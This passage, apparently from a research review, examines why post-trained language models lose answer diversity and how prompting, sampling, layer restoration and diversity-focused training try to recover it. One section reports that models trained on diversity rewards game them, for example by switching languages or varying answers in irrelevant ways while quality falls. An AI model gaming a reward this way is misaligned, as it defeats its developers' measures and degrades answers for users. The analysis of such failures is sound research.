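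The Olmo 3 scores include both outcomes, though 16 attempts are far too few to test what happens at 256. On algebra and geometry, all six RL-Zero models still beat the base model with 16 attempts. On MBPP, the final Instruct model beat its own SFT checkpoint with one attempt (37.8% to 32.3%) but trailed it with 16 (53.2% to 54.8%). The gap at 16 attempts is eight problems out of 500, so it may be chance. On HumanEval, Think led Instruct with one attempt (87.7% to 81.2%) but trailed it with 16 (95.7% to 98.2%).

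### Finding where diversity fell and finding the cause

The largest drop in the Think line came between the base model and the SFT checkpoint. The new training method, the new examples, the new prompt format or the reliance on only two teacher models could have caused this drop, and the data can't separate them because all four were introduced at once.

The Think and Instruct lines went through the same three methods in the same order but lost diversity at different stages, so the sequence of methods can't by itself determine where the loss occurs. Karouzos and colleagues go further in their abstract, saying that the composition of the data determines the collapse. In the body of the paper, they say only that data composition and collapse vary together, and they leave direct tests with altered data to future research. The two lines also had different starting points, and each was trained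 only once, so nobody knows how much the results would change if the developers repeated the same training.

A stronger test is to train models deliberately to favour one answer. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) did this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, using questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to put one's own wishes or the group's first. They then asked the models about situations that the training hadn't covered. They trained two copies of a model for each of six such value dimensions, one towards each side, for a total of 12 runs. If a model had merely drifted towards the answer it already preferred, both copies would have moved in the same direction.

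Dierking and colleagues used SFT to train GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to prefer one side. The models chose that side on nearly all new questions well before finishing one pass through the training examples. The trained side also became dominant when they trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO and Llama 3.1 with RLHF. Although all the training questions were multiple-choice, the models showed the same preference when answering in their own words. With more training, they also became worse at arguing for the other side when told to.

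Because the researchers controlled the data, they can conclude that one-sided examples caused the narrowing, but not which method narrows most. They ran DPO and RLHF on different models, and step counts and penalty strengths aren't comparable across methods. Their data was also one-sided by design, whereas an ordinary training set might contain ten good horse names, with some merely rated higher than others.

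To separate the effect of the data from that of the method, a developcould train four copies of one checkpoint, one for each combination of method (SFT or DPO) and data (a narrow or a broad set of responses to the same prompts). If the narrow set reduced variety by the same amount under both methods, and the broad set preserved it under both, the data would be the cause. If DPO reduced variety even on the broad set and SFT didn't, DPO would be the likely cause. The copies would need to reach about the same quality before being compared, since a copy that had learned less would probably also have lost less variety.

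## Whether missing answers are lost or only rarely sampled

Comparing checkpoints can show when a model's answers narrowed, but not whether the model can still produce the answers that stopped appearing. Suppose someone asks a model ten times to name a planet and never gets Neptune. The model may be unable to produce that answer, it may produce it once in a thousand responses, or it may produce it immediately when the user asks for a different planet. Ten samples can't distinguish these cases. Sampling more would eventually yield a rare answer, and asking for a different planet would yield one the model gives readily, but if the model can't produce the answer, the model itself has to be changed.

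If a model gives an answer with probability $p$, an evaluator needs $\ln 0.1 / \ln(1-p)$ draws, rounded up, for a 90% chance of seeing it.

| Probability per draw | Chance of appearing in ten draws | Draws for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 22 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2,302 |

Ten draws without Neptune rule out very little, because they would happen 5% of the time even if the model gave Neptune with a probability of 26%. By the same standard, a thousand draws without it would rule out probabilities above about 0.3%.

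A model that samples from all its tokens can in principle produce any answer, because no token has a probability of exactly zero. But top-p and min-p sampling discard improbable tokens, so an answer that starts with a discarded token can't appear however many samples are drawn. An evaluator should turn these settings off before concluding that training has removed an answer. A leading question, such as which planet is farthest from the Sun, can show that the model can still produce the answer "Neptune", but not how often it would do so without the hint.

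### Asking for a different answer

Zhang and colleagues tested how much variety a change of prompt could recover on NoveltyBench's 100 hand-written prompts. They drew eight responses per prompt from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, and compared plain repetition with three alternatives:

- a new paraphrase of the request for each response
- a system prompt (an instruction that precedes the conversation) telling the model to give each user a novel answer
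- a request for a different answer, with all the earlier answers still in the conversation.

Eight of the researchers had also answered every prompt once. Paraphrases and the system prompt increased diversity only slightly, but asking for a different answer made all three models' answers roughly as diverse as those of the eight researchers. The models could evidently produce more answers to many of these prompts than they gave by default.

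The human standard was fairly low, since all eight writers worked or studied at the same institution, and Zhang and colleagues expect a broader group to be more varied. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro also scored higher than the writers on utility, but this may be partly because the models wrote whole sentences, which a reward model may score higher than short answers such as the writers' "Greg" and "17".

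Asking for a different answer may work better than the system prompt's general instruction to be novel because it rules out particular answers. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 1% of the time. If the request removed the common answer and left the other answers in the same proportions to one another, the rare answer's share would rise to 10% (0.01/0.10). The draws needed for a 90% chance of seeing it would fall from 230 to 22.

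Variety within a conversation doesn't guarantee variety between users. If a model always suggested the same eight horse names in the same order, every conversation of eight requests would contain eight distinct names, but a thousand owners who each asked once would all get the first one, Silver Mist. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' default distributions lack this variety and that users have to elicit it deliberately.

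Verbalized Sampling, the prompting method proposed alongside the typicality-bias theory, asks a model for several responses at once, with a probability for each. When asked for one horse name, a model that favours typical text will give its most typical one. When asked for four names with probabilities, it has to write a list, and a program can then pick one at random. Different users could get different names even if the model wrote the same list every time. However, the stated probabilities may be wrong, as they often were for survey answers.

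Zhang, Wang and Soh used this method on their version of CoverageQA. They requested four answers at a time and repeated each request 32 times, which gave 128 answers per question, as in their ordinary test. The answers within each list were not independent draws, because earlier answers could influence later ones. They also raised the response limit from 64 to 1,024 tokens. Liu and colleagues likewise found that asking for all the answers in one response gave a more diverse set than asking for one or two at a time.

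### When embeddings and idea counts disagree

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the prompt "Write a metaphor about" a topic, which they chose before seeing any results. Each still asked for one metaphor per response. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to work out what most language models would write and do something else. They used 12 topics and 15 models, with 50 responses for each combination. All five rewordings raised average embedding diversity, both within models and in the pool of all models.

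For three of the prompts, Claude Fable 5 then sorted samples of 100 responses per topic by main idea. The table compares the original request with the poet version.

| Measure | Original request | Poet version |
|---|---|---|
| Average embedding distance, pooled | 0.341 | 0.443 |
| Effective rank, pooled | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Most common idea, share of classified responses | 48% | 34% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 |

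*Effective rank* measures roughly how many directions the embeddings vary in. It nearly tripled, while the number of ideas rose by only about a fifth. The increase in ideas wasn't consistent enough across topics to be statistically significant (the smallest p-value in any test on idea counts was 0.39). The version that told models to avoid the obvious metaphor gave almost the same number of ideas, 3.97.

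Effective rank ignores how far apart the responses are, so tiny differences in wording that point in many directions can raise it without any new ideas. By this measure, time was among the most varied of the 12 topics, although most of its metaphors mention a river. The average distance accounts for the size of the differences, but it can't separate new ideas from new vocabulary either.

The idea count has the opposite weakness. It includes only ideas that occur in at least ten of the 100 responses, so it can miss many rare ones. For example, if the original request produces 50 rivers, 30 thieves and 20 mirrors, the effective number is 2.80. If the reworded request produces 30 rivers, 20 thieves, 10 mirrors and 40 other metaphors that occur once each, the effective number falls slightly to 2.75 when only the three common ideas are counted, but rises to 15.7 when all of them are.

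Something like this may have happened, because the share of responses that fitted none of the common ideas rose from 20% to between 39% and 45% under the two rewordings. Those responses could be new metaphors or ones too vague to classify, so the result doesn't show whether rewording adds ideas. A better test would label every response, however rare its idea, and check whether readers like the rare ones, since Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure quality.

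NoveltyBench used a classifier and found little benefit from a system prompt asking for novelty, which agrees better with the idea count than with the embeddings. Rewording the request also did little to make the models differ from one another. Under four of the five variants, their average responses were 3% to 12% closer together than under the original request.

### Limits of raising the temperature

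Raising the temperature can increase the probability of nonsense more than that of missing answers. Suppose a model's next token is "Mars" with a probability of 98% and "Neptune" with 1%, and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 1% equally. At temperature 1.5, Neptune rises to 2.3%, but the unsuitable tokens together rise to 49%. Min-p with a threshold of 0.1 would remove all the unsuitable tokens, but it would also remove Neptune.

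Real distributions are usually less extreme, and on CoverageQA a temperature of 1.5 raised coverage with little loss of precision. Raising the temperature is harder to do well for stories, because one bad token can ruin everything after it. Springer and colleagues sampled stories at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.1. For models with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, higher temperatures lowered the quality scores from an LLM judge and, beyond a certain point, stopped adding diversity.

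### Restoring layers and choosing between models

A base model and its post-trained version have the same layers but different weights. Zhang, Wang and Soh replaced one continuous block of the post-trained model's layers with the corresponding layers from the base model, without further training. They chose the block using 40 requests for a random digit or letter within a stated range. Among the hybrids that put at least 90% as much probability on valid characters as the post-trained model did, they picked the one that spread that probability most evenly. The chosen block had six layers for Llama 3.1 8B, 16 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 11 for Gemma 2 9B.

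On CoverageQA, the hybrids raised coverage by 169.5% on average and lowered precision by 1.8%. In creative writing, embedding diversity rose by 42.5% and an LLM judge's quality scores fell by 2.1%. Averaging all the weights of the two models raised diversity less, by 27.3%, and lowered quality more, by 6.0%. The hybrids also remained more varied than the post-trained models at temperature 1.5 and with Verbalized Sampling, so those methods had not recovered all the missing variety.

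This is good evidence that the missing answers could be recovered with most of Llama's and Gemma's post-trained layers still in place. It doesn't show that the post-trained models still contained those answers, because the restored layers came from another model. Some answers may also have been just below the min-p cut-off and needed only a small increase in probability to appear. A 169.5% gain from a coverage of 0.10 would still leave 73% of the listed answers missing.

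One of the study's checks can't be right as described. To show that the choice of block matters, the researchers restored the same number of layers at the end of each model. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the chosen block is already the last 16 of 28 layers, so both versions should be the same hybrid, but the paper reports much lower precision for the end-of-model version.

If one model doesn't give an answer, another might. Liu and colleagues trained a router, a program that predicts which of 18 open models will give the best set of 50 answers to a question. On 200 held-out WildChat prompts, its choices had a diversity coverage of 26.3%, compared with 23.8% for the best single model and 33.0% for choosing the best model for each prompt. But the average number of distinct answers fell from 42.6 to 38.1, while average quality rose from 3.0 to 3.6. The router raised the score by choosing models with better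 answers, so the gain isn't evidence that it recovered missing ones. On NoveltyBench's hand-written prompts, the same router's gain, from 38.6% to 39.3%, wasn't statistically significant, but another version's gain, to 40.7%, was.

### Training for variety

Developers can also try to preserve variety during training. A method that recovers missing answers should improve several independent measures of variety without making the answers worse, so experiments with these methods also test the measures.

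Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) changes the preference pairs used in DPO. It samples many responses to a prompt, then picks a rare, high-quality one as the preferred response and a common, low-quality one as the rejected response. Training then makes the rare response more likely relative to the common one.

*Forty Shades of Blue* introduces a form of mode-conditioned RL called MoDA. During training, the model answers each prompt in six roles, described only as "You are role 1" and so on. If a response passes the quality threshold described earlier, it earns a reward for its embedding distance from the nearest of the other five responses. The model learns how the roles should differ through training. When no role is given, it answers normally.

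The paper tests both methods on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off. The diversity scores in the table are for held-out Infinity-Chat prompts, and answer quality is the NoveltyBench score out of 10.

| Model | Embedding distance | Vendi Score | Entailment-based score | Answer quality | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.132 | 1.83 | 0.400 | 4.58 | 62.9% |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 2.86 | 0.410 | 4.87 | 66.2% |
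| MoDA | 0.482 | 4.40 | 0.472 | 5.47 | 73.2% |

DivPO doubled the embedding distance but barely changed the entailment-based score, which comes from a classifier trained to detect whether responses imply each other. These figures come from a paper that proposes a competing method, and DivPO may have been tuned less carefully than that method. With reasoning on, DivPO raised the embedding distance from 0.136 to 0.200 and lowered benchmark accuracy from 75.8% to 71.7%.

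MoDA improved on all three diversity measures, by far the most on embedding distance, which is closest to what its training rewarded. Its benchmark accuracy also rose, with most of the gain coming from two of the seven benchmarks. That accuracy is weak evidence of the quality of its varied answers, because the benchmark questions were answered without a role. The NoveltyBench score, which also improved, is more relevant to that quality.

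MoDA's results were less encouraging with reasoning switched on. Its embedding distance on NoveltyBench rose from 0.258 to 0.800, but answer quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. On Infinity-Chat, the distance reached 0.909, an average similarity of about 0.09. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.11 between answers to unrelated prompts. The two papers used different embedding models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but an evaluator should check whether answers this dissimilar still address the same question.

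Springer and colleagues start earlier, in pretraining. Their *annotation-anchored training* adds short tags to pretraining documents, giving details such as topic, location and characters. The model learns to write tags and then text that fits them. During fine-tuning, it learns to write good responses from given tags but gets almost no training on writing the tags, so its choice of tags should stay about as varied as before. When someone asks for a story, the model first writes tags, which might set the story in Baghdad, and then writes the story.

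The entropy of story labels for their largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, was 8.56 for the base version, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 with the new method. The method therefore closed 85% of the gap:

$$\frac{8.30-6.88}{8.56-6.88} = 0.85$$

The same calculation gives 73% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters and 56% for the one with a billion. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks stayed within about 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning at every size. An LLM judge rated the largest model's stories higher than those from ordinary fine-tuning at the same level of diversity.

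The same Qwen model wrote the training tags, labelled the finished stories and judged their quality. Some of the tags and labels describe the same things, such as location, so the method may do especially well on this measure. Embedding diversity also rose on three sets of chat prompts, which makes it less likely that the gain depends on the labels alone.

### When the diversity score becomes the target

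A measure that works on existing models can fail once developers train a model to score well on it. In the simplest failure, the model varies its answers in irrelevant ways. The version of MoDA that *Forty Shades of Blue* trained on the diversity reward alone had the highest diversity scores of all the versions, but its benchmark accuracy collapsed when it answered in roles. Adding quality and diversity together worked poorly at all three weightings the researchers tried. The lowest weight on diversity increased variety only modestly, while the two higher weights increased it more but again damaged accuracy in roles. Without a penalty for mixing languages, some models earned diversity rewards by switching language, and quality fell.

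In the paper's showcase example, the prompt was to name a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but oddly, four of them had "night" in the title: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. The six answers would get full marks for distinctness, although a reader might doubt that *The Night Fire* often appears in such lists.

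A model rewarded for diversity could also learn to give lists instead of single answers, as some Gemini models already do without such a reward. MoDA's penalty for excessive length should discourage long lists, but a list of five capital cities is short enough to avoid the penalty, so the evaluator's rule for counting lists still matters.

Training a model can also make a classifier less accurate on that model's responses, even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose a model can retell a story in plain English or in an invented dialect, and the classifier wrongly counts plain retellings as new 5% of the time and dialect ones 50% of the time. Training that rewards new answers will favour the dialect, so the error rate on the model's responses will climb from 5% towards 50%. NoveltyBench's classifier was 79% accurate on responses from ordinary models, but it may be less accurate on responses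 from a model trained against it.

Testing with a measure that wasn't used in training helps to detect this problem. MoDA's entailment-based score partly serves that purpose, and its results don't always match those from embeddings. When the researchers trained another model, GLM-4-9B, its embedding distance on NoveltyBench rose from 0.408 to 0.521, but its entailment-based score fell from 0.544 to 0.502 and answer quality fell from 4.14 to 2.70. Layer restoration is less exposed to the problem because Zhang, Wang and Soh chose the layers using random digits and letters, then tested them on stories and factual questions. The selection therefore didn't reward unusual prose or errors by the story judge.

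### Does the remedy have to come in training?

Springer and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for changing how models are trained. They showed that prompting for variety doesn't close the gap between base and post-trained models. In a controlled experiment, they also fine-tuned models on about 200,000 short stories with 5, 14 or 48 equally common topics. The diversity of the output followed that of the training stories after ordinary fine-tuning, but depended much less on it after annotation-anchored training. The sampling settings were the same, so the difference came from training.

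The MoDA experiments support the same conclusion. Numbered roles alone made the original model's answers somewhat more varied, but training raised embedding diversity a further 77%. Switching off Olmo 3's reasoning text mostly failed to restore variety. In practice, most people will never learn a special prompt, so what they see depends on the model's default behaviour.

Schaeffer and colleagues reply that providers can reword requests or add system prompts without involving users. They also question the evidence that sampling methods don't work, because it relied on min-p. Schaeffer and two co-authors had earlier reanalyzed human ratings collected by min-p's developers and found no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality, diversity or the balance between them, so min-p was a weak test of what sampling methods can do. The best evidence for their side is still NoveltyBench, where three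 models with no extra training matched eight people once the conversation ruled out the models' earlier answers.

The two kinds of remedy also overlap. When Springer and colleagues stopped their 2.5-billion-parameter model from writing tags before its stories, the diversity of those stories fell from 8.30 to 7.01, close to the 6.88 from ordinary fine-tuning. The weights hadn't changed, so the earlier gain depended on the extra text as well as the training. MoDA also needs a role in the prompt to produce varied answers.

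Training looks more necessary for stories than for short answers. A prompt for another horse name or African capital can exclude the previous answers exactly, but excluding one plot still allows many near-copies of it. However, no experiment here compares the best prompt with the best training method on the same model. A fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of text per answer, counting tags, lists and earlier answers, and would ask people which of the additional answers they were glad to have.
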